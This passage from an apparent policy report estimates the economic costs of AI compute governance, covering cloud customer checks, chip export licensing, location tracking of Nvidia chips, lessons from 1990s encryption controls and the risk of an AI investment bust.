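Anti-money-laundering rules recover very little criminal money. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize about 0.2% of the proceeds of crime that pass through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, found a higher rate in Europe in 2016, where authorities froze about 2% and finally confiscated about 1%. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), calculated that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered.

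Seizures are an incomplete measure, though, because the rules may also deter crimes that nobody can count. Bank reports help with other cases too. The congressional auditors surveyed investigators at six federal agencies, and more than 70% had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. But after decades of checks there is still no good estimate of how much crime the rules prevent, so supporters of customer checks for AI should not assume that a costly system will be effective.

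The wider economic harm comes from banks refusing to serve customers. Suppose a bank earns $100 a year from each of 10,000 money-transfer businesses, and expects a $2 million fine because of one of them. The fine would exceed the $1 million the bank earns from the whole group, so it closes all 10,000 accounts, although 9,999 of the businesses have done nothing wrong. Closer checks could find the guilty one, but they are worth paying for only if they cost less than $100 per account.

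Banks do behave like this. In a 2018 report by the same auditors, about 80% of banks near the Mexican border said they limited or refused accounts for types of customer that drew closer official scrutiny. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020), by Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar, found that the number of banks handling payments for foreign banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments grew. The fall was steeper in countries with weak controls on illicit money. The rules caused only part of it, since low profits and other factors also contributed.

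### Checking who rents the chips

A register of chips shows who owns them, but not who rents them from a cloud company. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify their customers and verify the identity of the foreign ones. According to National Law Review, the proposal would also require reports on foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and would go beyond monitoring by letting the department bar certain foreign customers.

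The department expected 897 companies to spend an average of 274 hours learning the rule and setting up a programme, and 692 companies to spend 184 hours each dealing with foreign resellers and customers. That comes to about 373,000 hours, or $38 million at the $102.30 an hour the department used for its own staff. Updating and certifying the programmes would then take about 84,000 hours a year and cost under $9 million.

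These estimates are probably too low. The department allowed 20 minutes to identify a customer, check the details and file the record. A company that spent its whole 274 hours on this could process only 822 customers. If staff did the work by hand, a company with a million foreign customers would need 333,000 hours, nearly as many as the department expected for the entire industry. The department also put its own cost of reviewing 500 notifications at $409,200, but the staff numbers, hours and pay it lists multiply to about $1 million.

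Even so, the paperwork would be cheap. If the $38 million estimate were too low by a factor of 15, as the official forecast for Sarbanes-Oxley was, the cost would be $570 million, in an industry with annual sales of hundreds of billions of dollars. A pause that left chips idle would soon cost more than the paperwork. Each check takes twenty minutes of staff time, which costs $34. On the Carnegie paper's assumptions, a GB200 chip earns an average of $7 an hour, so leaving one chip idle for five hours would cost about as much as the check.

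In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS Providers*, the industry lawyers Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the rule potentially burdensome and its definition of covered services "expansive". The definition included free trials and services such as the system that translates website names into addresses. The i2Coalition, which submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), is a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized firms, and the fixed cost of a compliance programme is a heavier burden for them.

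The department refused to exempt small firms, arguing that attackers could use any unregulated provider. It offered an exemption to companies with a good programme for preventing abuse, but they would have to apply for it and report every year. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, and no final version had appeared by February 2026.

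A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if they know the site will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau, which runs American export controls, expects sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which set country quotas on chips but was never enforced.

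The new rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over five weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $1.1 million a month to rent, which few customers can afford. Checking all of those customers thoroughly would therefore be cheap. If there were 5,000 of them and each check took 100 hours at $102.30 an hour, the total would be $51 million.

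Customers trying to evade the rule could split a large order among several accounts or shell companies. The rule deals with this by adding up computing power across linked data centres and looking at where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. This makes the check harder, so a cloud company may find it simpler to refuse anyone with Chinese connections, even though some of those customers would be well below the threshold and legal to serve. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest, which would let them keep the business but make their data centres less flexible.

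### Approval beforehand or records afterwards

The November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks smugglers might divert them to China. If a buyer there has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter only has to report the sale. The government gets information in both cases, but only buyers without a US headquarters have to wait for an answer.

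Most monitoring designs need only records. The requirements that make someone wait are mainly rules on sales and training, as the table shows.

| Measure | What it requires | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and sales | Records | Nothing |
| Disclosures every two weeks | Records and audits | Nothing |
| Location checks | Automatic signals | Nothing, unless a failed check stops the chip |
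| Re-running a sample of past work | Records | Nothing |
| Cloud customer checks | Identification by the seller | A new customer's account |
| Plan A's rule on resale | Government permission | Chips that someone has already bought |
| MIRI's rule for runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and supervision | The training run |
| US licences for the five countries | Government permission | Delivery of the chips |
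| US laboratory tests of chips for China | A test of each shipment | Delivery of the chips |

Records reveal a violation only after it has happened. A report of a chip sale does little good if a smuggler has already moved the chips to a hidden site. Prior approval therefore makes more sense for chip sales than for a training run that takes weeks, which inspectors could discover and stop halfway. But waiting for approval to train is less wasteful than waiting for chips, because the developer can use its computers for something else in the meantime.

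A small shortage of reviewers can produce a long wait. If an agency can decide 100 applications a week and receives 110, it has a backlog of 520 after a year, and a new applicant waits more than five weeks. That delay could cost a 100-megawatt site with its chips already installed about $240 million in lost income. The agency could prevent this by hiring a tenth more reviewers, or governments could agree to approve applications automatically if nobody answers them within, say, two weeks. Automatic approval would be risky for exports to likely smugglers, but reasonable for a known company moving chips between two registered sites.

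Delaying many data centres would cost more than most of the monitoring equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion in 2026, enough for about 240 sites of 100 megawatts at Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt. Delaying all of them by a month would cost their owners $11–14 billion (0.01% of world output) if they had not yet bought the chips, and up to $48 billion (0.04%) if the chips were already standing idle. A year's delay before the chips were bought would cost about $130 billion (0.1%). The loss to the people who would have used the computing could be several times larger, so a licensing system that regularly took a year would be an economic problem even without any limit on AI.

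## Lost chip sales and divided markets

An exporter loses a little of a chip's value while waiting a month for a licence, but loses the whole sale if the licence is refused. Critics of monitoring often point to lost sales. In 2025, for example, Nvidia lost billions of dollars of sales when the US government restricted exports of one of its chips to China. The export restriction caused that loss, and would have done so even if no chips had been tracked. Monitoring itself loses a sale only when a buyer who is free to buy a monitored chip distrusts it and buys from a rival supplier instead.

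### Sales that governments forbid

The US government keeps lists of foreign companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measures what such controls cost the seller. It compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to controls with suppliers whose customers did not.

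The affected suppliers became more likely to drop their Chinese customers, including those the controls did not cover. There was no sign that they made up for this by moving business home or to friendly countries. Their share prices fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a loss of roughly $860 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Profits and employment at these firms also fell, as did bank lending to them.

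The $130 billion is the drop in what investors thought all the suppliers' future profits were worth, not a yearly loss. At an interest rate of 6%, it equals about $8 billion a year, or less than 0.01% of world output. The figure also leaves out whatever foreign rivals gained. The comparison is imperfect because the government targets companies in fast-growing strategic industries, and their suppliers may differ from other firms in ways that also affect share prices. Still, the study is good evidence that bans hurt the firms whose technology they protect, and that the damage extends beyond the banned sales.

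Suppliers probably dropped some customers not subject to export controls because they could not be sure where their products would end up. Tracking might reduce this caution.

Nvidia's own losses are easier to see. The company had designed a weakened chip, the H20, to sell in China under earlier American limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for it, and for a similar chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, to "safeguard our national and economic security", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia told investors in May that it had written off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and orders, and had failed to ship another $2.5 billion of the chips that quarter. It expected to lose a further $8 billion of sales in the next one. The write-off partly overlaps with the lost sales, which would have paid for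 some of the written-off chips. The lost sales total $10.5 billion, compared with actual sales of about $91 billion in those two quarters.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, extended limits on chip exports well beyond China. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. Most other countries, including Switzerland, Poland and India, would each have had a basic quota of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which companies that met security standards could have exceeded. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) explains that the rule was already in force while the Commerce Department took comments for 120 days. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

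Nvidia said the rule threatened innovation and economic growth worldwide. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries with quotas would doubt whether they could rely on American suppliers and would look to China. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, wrote that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip firms by 80%. That estimate seems too high, because most computing power for frontier AI is in the United States, which the rule did not restrict, or China, which earlier rules already covered. Smith's objection was more plausible, since a government planning data centres for the next decade cares about future supply as well as this year's quota.

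Nobody found out who was right, because the Trump administration announced two days before the deadline that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it.

### Why Nvidia's later sales prove little

Boston Consulting Group made a more testable forecast in March 2020. It predicted that US chip companies would lose 16% of their revenue and eight percentage points of world market share within three to five years if the restrictions of the time stayed in place. Under a complete ban on sales to China, it said, they would lose 37% of their revenue. The US government then tightened the restrictions several times, though it never banned all sales. In 2024 American companies still had about half of the world market, slightly more than before the forecast.

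Nvidia's results look even less like the predictions. The company reported sales of $115.8 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. It expects about $130 billion in the following quarter while assuming no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

These figures show that a chipmaker can thrive without China during a boom. But demand for AI chips grew enormously over the same years for other reasons, so the figures don't show how much it would have sold without the controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, valued the Chinese market at $50 billion in May 2025. If Nvidia could have added all of that to its present sales, the controls would now be costing it about a tenth of its potential revenue.

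But it may not have been able to make the extra chips. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes how factories, packaging plants and memory makers have all struggled to keep up with demand. Suppose a company can make 100 chips and buyers want 130, including 20 for China. If the government bans sales to China, buyers elsewhere still want 110, so the company sells all 100, and other buyers get chips they would otherwise have missed. If the company could make 130, it would lose 20 sales.

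A ban therefore costs the seller least during a shortage, and should cost more as supply catches up. Supply may be catching up now, since Nvidia's commitments to suppliers recently rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. The H20 was partly an exception even in 2025, because Nvidia had already made the chips for the Chinese market and few other buyers wanted them.

Better tracking would also end some sales that the export ban has so far failed to stop. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Manufacturers earn revenue from chips that are later smuggled, so they could lose sales if smuggling stopped. That loss would be a cost of the export ban, because tracking would only enforce the ban.

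### Buyers who distrust a monitored chip

Nvidia made its main argument about trust in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it called remote controls in chips a gift to hackers. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. If a government can shut down a chip remotely, so can anyone who steals the government's access. The same chips run hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, so one flaw could do damage in many places at once. Nvidia argued that customers who know this will trust American technology less.

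This argument applies mainly to remote switches, which location checks don't need. Nvidia itself distinguished hardwired controls from optional software that the owner installs and controls, such as a phone's location finder. A location check adds code that an attacker might exploit, so it needs careful testing. But an attacker who only learned where a chip was could do much less harm than one who could turn it off.

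Buyers may not make such distinctions. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that summer to explain suspected backdoors in the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes the officials' concern as "tracking and positioning" capabilities. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. The dispute arose from this suspicion and from an American bill that would require tracking but had not passed.

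The sales that followed are the closest thing to a measure of distrust. By then the US government had agreed to license the H20 again, and in August Nvidia said it could ship $2–5 billion of the chips in the next quarter if political problems eased. It sold about $50 million. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the chips, and Nvidia blamed the missing orders on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Those orders would have added roughly 4–9% to the $57 billion Nvidia sold worldwide that quarter.

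Distrust of tracking probably caused only part of this loss. China's government also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare gives it a convenient reason to tell them to. Washington had just cut off H20 sales and then restored them, so Chinese buyers also had reason to doubt future supplies. China is also the buyer most likely to object to an American check. The figure is better read as a rough upper limit on how much distrust could reduce sales in one hostile market than as a forecast for Germany or Japan.

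### The bills and Nvidia's own software

American lawmakers have nevertheless moved closer to requiring location checks. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. In June, a group of companies that make tracking technology wrote to Congress to dispute the claim that the bill would hurt American sales abroad. Neither side is neutral, because these companies would gain business from the bill and chipmakers would bear its costs.

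By 9 December the House had put the Chip Security Act into its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on course to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The same package includes two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. Both would impose limits, while the Chip Security Act mainly requires monitoring.

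Passing all three together would make the cost of monitoring hard to measure. The committee text that Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a checking method, so the sales bans could start to affect trade well before the checks do. For example, if Nvidia's foreign sales fall in early 2027, the checks are unlikely to be the cause.

Nvidia announced its own location software in December 2025 and stressed that it had no kill switch, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported. Customers could choose whether to use it. The new requirement removes that choice for foreign neoclouds, and Nvidia says the tool will let them prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by American officials. This weakens the company's old distinction between optional software and imposed controls. It also suggests that Nvidia doesn't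 expect location checks to drive many of these customers away, although it made the decision under heavy political pressure over smuggling.

Some customers might even welcome the tracking software, judging by one seller's reaction. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance" because of the November licensing rule, and he worried that this would slow business. But he said his company would adopt the software if a promise to use it helped customers get approval.

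The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, likewise argues that location checks would let officials approve more exports without accepting more smuggling. But officials may not relax export licensing once the checks exist, and the bill's critics can fairly ask for a written promise that they will.

### How much diverted sales would cost the world

Nvidia's data-centre sales are about $430 billion a year. If 5% of that business went to rivals because of tracking, Nvidia would lose $21.5 billion a year. If the rival chips did a third less work for the same money, buyers would get about $7 billion less computing, or 0.006% of world output. If 20% of the business left, Nvidia would lose $86 billion and buyers would get about $29 billion less computing, or 0.024% of world output.

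Buyers who distrust American chips can switch only if rivals have chips to sell, and rivals might not be able to supply that many. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Its output has probably risen since.

The more serious worry is that the chip market could split permanently. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang makes this argument about bans, saying restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market at home. Two separate industries would each have to pay for the same research, and software written for one side's chips would need rewriting for the other's. Nvidia expects operating expenses, which include its research, of about $11 billion in the current quarter. If a second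 industry had to duplicate all of that, it would waste around $44 billion a year, or 0.04% of world output. Competition would offset some of this by lowering prices for buyers, since Nvidia now keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs.

Controls can also strengthen the country they target. CEPA's *US China tech controls face problematic diagnosis* describes a study of controls between 2007 and 2019 on technology with both civilian and military uses. The study found that Chinese firms responded with more high-quality innovations. This is bad for American strategy but less clearly bad for the world economy, because other countries can use some of those innovations.

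Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that dividing the world's high-technology trade into rival blocs could cost many countries around 5% of their GDP, which would seriously damage the global economy. However, the estimate covers far more than AI chips, and tariffs, export bans and China's drive for self-reliance had begun to divide the market years before anyone proposed tracking AI chips. If distrust of monitoring caused a fiftieth of such a split, its share of the loss would be 0.1% of GDP. A critic who blamed monitoring for much more than that would need to show that it had turned a partial division into a complete one.

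### Encryption in the 1990s

American companies have faced a similar problem before. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and exporters could get easy approval only for products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher using a network of workstations took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of the Netscape web browser. Foreign customers could see that they were buying a weaker product than Americans got.

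The Clipper chip, which had built-in access for officials, was a separate plan. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. Almost nobody chose to buy one, and the plan had failed by 1996.

Industry expected the export controls to do great damage. In 1995 the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer-company chief executives, warned that the controls could cost American firms $60 billion in sales and 200,000 jobs by 2000. In 1996 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, put the losses at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year and expected them to grow. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. These estimates cover different periods and different kinds of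 loss, but the panel's minimum was still far below the industry's warning.

Foreign competitors did appear. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. That year the American company RSA set up a business in Australia to sell strong encryption written there. Yet American firms still led the world in browsers, operating systems and databases when the controls ended, so the disaster industry had predicted had not happened. No one can say how much more they would have sold without the controls, or whether the warnings would have come true if the policy had lasted.

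The government eased the limits in 1996 and 1998, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export ordinary consumer products with encryption of any strength after a technical review. By then strong encryption was freely available on the internet and from foreign suppliers, so the controls stopped few people from getting it. The government was also under pressure, because online shopping needed strong encryption, a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to free it, and an appeals court had ruled against part of the policy. Some of the damage outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak export versions, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

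Encryption is in some ways a pessimistic comparison for AI chips. Foreign chip buyers have less reason to switch suppliers, because a location check, unlike a Clipper key, does not expose anyone's messages. They also have fewer alternatives, because competing with Nvidia requires some of the most complicated factories in the world, whereas a few programmers could write a rival encryption product from published mathematics.

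The comparison with the Clipper chip is closer for monitoring that inspects what the chips are computing. A customer who fears that an inspector will read its data has the same objection as a bank that refused to buy a Clipper phone. Taps that record only fingerprints of the traffic might resolve that objection, but a foreign customer would have to trust that the taps did nothing else.

### What changes if China joins

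Most of these losses depend on only American chips carrying the monitoring. Supporters of an international agreement can reply that if the United States and China both joined, Chinese chips would come with the same checks, and buyers could not avoid them by switching. New suppliers elsewhere would have trouble offering unmonitored alternatives, because the most advanced factories depend on machines sold only by the Dutch company ASML. An agreement would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but it would not have to cover dozens of potential chipmakers.

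This reply addresses lost sales well, but distrust less well. For example, an American chip might do work worth $70,000 to a buyer, and a rival's chip $55,000. Each sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make. The buyer would give up $20,000 of value to avoid being monitored. The table shows the results under three arrangements.

| Which chips have monitoring | What the buyer would give up to avoid it | What the buyer chooses | American seller's lost profit | Loss to the world |
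|---|---|---|---|---|
| American only | $20,000 | Rival chip | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Both | $20,000 | American chip | None | $20,000 |
| Both, with checks that the buyer trusts more | $2,000 | American chip | None | $2,000 |

If the buyer's fear reflects a real danger, the world is worse off in the second row than in the first, even though the American company keeps its customer, because the buyer can no longer avoid something it strongly dislikes. If the fear is groundless, the world loses little when the buyer stays with the better chip. In both cases, a joint agreement helps most when it makes the checks more trustworthy, for example through devices that engineers from both countries design and inspect. A treaty that put American-controlled devices in every chip would protect Nvidia's sales without removing the reason for the distrust.

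An agreement might also reopen trade that is now illegal. India offers an encouraging precedent. Its nuclear tests had cut it off from most foreign uranium and reactors for decades, and by 2008 its nuclear power stations were so short of fuel that they ran at about half their capacity. That year the main supplier countries lifted the ban in return for international inspections of India's civilian plants and other commitments. With imported uranium, its reactors were running at nearly 80% of capacity within about four years. Supporters of the deal had also promised American reactor sales, but these did not follow, largely because India passed a law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

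Trade in AI chips could reopen in the same uneven way. Washington restricts sales to China partly because it wants to stay ahead and partly because it fears military uses. A register of chip locations would settle neither concern. A strict agreement on training would do more, because China could no longer use extra chips to train a forbidden model, but it could still use them to run military software. The conditions Washington attached to some chip sales to China in January 2026 show that it will sometimes allow trade if it comes with monitoring. The AI Overwatch Act, however, would both require chip tracking and bar sales of the best chips to China.

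China would also have to want the chips. Chinese experts quoted in *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, say American curbs are speeding up the development of domestic alternatives. A government that has paid for those alternatives may keep protecting them after the curbs end. Nvidia forecast no data-centre sales in China ten months after Washington began considering licences for a better chip than the H20. The forecast may reflect China's reluctance to buy, slow licensing or simply caution.

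Even a partial reopening could outweigh the sales lost to distrust. If an agreement let Nvidia win half of the $50 billion market that Huang described, Nvidia would gain $25 billion a year, slightly more than it would lose if tracking drove away 5% of its current business.

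## A sudden fall in AI investment

An agreement that made investors doubt the future of AI could cost the economy far more than lost chip sales, because companies are building data centres very fast and partly with borrowed money. If the agreement led companies to expect lower profits from AI, they might cut their building plans. Suppliers would lose orders, lenders would lose money and shareholders would be poorer. As all of them spent less, output would fall.

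Monitoring alone would reduce AI investment very little. Worldwide spending on data centres is almost $1 trillion in 2026. If monitoring raised the cost of a data centre by 1%, and companies responded by building 2% less, spending would fall by about $20 billion, or 0.02% of world output. A large fall would require something that lowered companies' expected earnings, such as a limit on AI training.

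### What companies have promised to spend

Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle) had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The total includes some items unrelated to data centres. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

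Much of this does not yet appear as debt in the companies' accounts. Morgan Stanley counted roughly $3 trillion of such commitments at seven companies, on top of about $770 billion in debts and leases that do appear, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The two counts overlap, so adding them together would count some amounts twice.

Most of the biggest spenders on AI can no longer fund their investment from the cash their businesses generate. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together plan to invest up to $828 billion this year. In the third quarter, all except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told the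 reporter that the companies' borrowing could make credit more expensive for other businesses, and that a downturn among the tech giants could spread through the economy.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion of orders on the big cloud companies' books, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Ookla*. If a limit on training lowered the two AI companies' future revenue, they might be unable to pay for everything they had ordered. A cloud company that had signed a 15-year lease to fill a five-year order would still owe rent for the other ten years.

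These commitments would also slow the fall in investment. Companies can't easily cancel signed leases and half-built data centres, so builders and suppliers would keep getting paid for a while. The companies' owners would bear the cost of buildings they no longer wanted.

### What AI investment adds to growth

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate. Business investment grew at a 12.7% rate and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Officials later raised their estimate of overall growth to 4.3%.

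Investment adds to economic growth only when it increases, so the economy would slow even if AI investment only stopped rising. If AI investment is 2.5% of GDP and grows by 40% in a year, it adds one percentage point to growth. If it then stays at that level, about 3.5% of GDP, it adds nothing the next year. If it instead falls by 40%, it subtracts 1.4 points.

Imports reduce how much AI investment adds to American GDP. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys $100 of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 for investment and subtract $100 for imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, finds that these additions and subtractions were about equal in the third quarter. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ,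 reports analysts' estimate that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from growth. Together, these figures suggest that AI investment added about 1.5 points to growth before imports are subtracted, and almost nothing afterward.

That is probably too low for a normal quarter, because buyers were hurrying to import equipment before a 15% tariff on products made from polysilicon, the raw material of chips, took effect on 4 December. Chinn's figures also don't separate the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic work. James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026), which used the first estimate, called AI investment's contribution big before subtracting imports and "more modest" afterwards.

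Imports reduce the loss to the United States but not to the world, because if an American company cancels an order for Taiwanese servers, Taiwan loses the production. The effect on world output therefore depends on AI investment's contribution before imports are subtracted. If worldwide spending on data centres fell by half, the direct loss would be about $500 billion, or 0.4% of world output, much of it in Taiwan and South Korea. Workers who lost their jobs would also spend less, which might raise the loss to 0.6%.

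Other investment would fill part of the gap. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) argues that AI is taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy. Investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and computer prices rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter after decades of decline. Housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, mainly because of high interest rates. An electrician who lost work at a data centre might find work on a housing project within months, but a factory that packages AI chips would be harder to repurpose.

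### Falling share prices

A fall in share prices reduces output if it leads shareholders to spend less or makes it harder for companies to raise money. Baker thinks rising share prices have been supporting American spending, because consumption grew at a 3.8% rate in the third quarter while total wages, after inflation, had risen only 0.6% in a year. A common estimate is that people cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, a lasting $10 trillion fall would reduce spending by about $300 billion a year, or 0.25% of world output.

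Large falls don't always last. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its value, a one-day record, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that had apparently cost little to train. Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. The shares recovered within months, and spending on AI kept rising. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by 142% in 2025, to $219 billion. An agreement that limited training could do more lasting damage than DeepSeek did, because it would forbid one of the main uses of the chips, whereas cheaper AI can attract more users.

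Investors' reaction in September 2026 to talk of a slowdown is a closer test. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of new models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and other AI leaders backed him. On Monday, Nvidia's shares closed 3.3% lower and AMD's 4% lower, but a fund tracking the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost only 0.5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). High oil prices and rising interest rates were also depressing shares that day.

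*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the biggest buyers of chips, rose 1.4% to 2% that morning. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building and collect the profits from what they already had. Share prices can therefore overstate or understate the damage to the economy. For example, Alphabet's shareholders might gain if it cancelled a data centre, even though the people building it would lose their work.

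On 29 September the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside audits. A week later Nvidia's shares reached a record high. Investors apparently did not see audits as a threat to chip sales, though the accord is voluntary. Luria also doubted that the companies were slowing down, so a binding limit could have had a much larger effect on shares than September's announcements.

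Markets reacted much worse to the midterm elections. Rahman (2026) reports in *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost* that the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and Nvidia lost more than $440 billion in market value on 5 November, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Investors feared closer scrutiny of AI companies and obstacles to building data centres. This is some evidence that limits on construction would frighten investors more than audits would.

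But AI shares have also fallen heavily without any news about regulation. Alphabet lost about $500 billion on 29 October after reporting weaker growth than expected. By 20 November Nvidia was 47.5% below its October record, a loss of more than $2.5 trillion, even though it had just reported very strong demand for its chips. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) lists causes including tighter credit, turmoil in Nvidia's leadership and doubts that AI spending can last. On 4 December Nvidia's shares were down nearly 8% after reports that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets and that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing (Inquisitr, *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide*, 2026).

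A bust could therefore happen without an agreement, so only the added risk can be attributed to one. It is too early to say whether this autumn's fall in share prices has reduced output, because official fourth-quarter figures are not yet out.

### The telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002

The telecoms bust is an example of investment and share prices falling together. In the late 1990s American telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Some expected internet traffic to double every few months, but it doubled only about once a year. Telecoms investment reached roughly $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of American GDP, and then fell by about half over three years. The Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and many of the telecoms companies went bankrupt.

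The damage to the wider economy was milder than these figures suggest. The American recession of 2001 lasted eight months, and output fell by less than 1%. Unemployment rose from about 4% in 2000 to just over 6% in mid-2003. Telecoms caused only part of this damage, since the collapse of other internet companies, the attacks of September 2001 and several accounting scandals also contributed.

An AI bust could be larger than the telecoms bust. The $828 billion that five companies plan to invest this year is about 2.6% of American GDP, more than twice the telecoms share, although some of it pays for warehouses and foreign sites. The Federal Reserve might also have less freedom to cut interest rates. It cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, but in September 2026 investors expected another increase because inflation was high.

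But today's biggest spenders are much richer than the telecoms start-ups were. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year, so it could absorb large losses without going bankrupt, though Oracle and the neoclouds are more exposed.

The leftover equipment would be less useful this time. Fibre could sit unused for years, and it later made internet access cheaper, but an AI chip left idle for three years would lose about two-thirds of its value. Buildings and power connections would last longer.

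On this evidence, an AI bust could plausibly cause a recession in the United States and a much worse one in Taiwan, where chips are a far larger part of the economy. It would hurt most other countries less.

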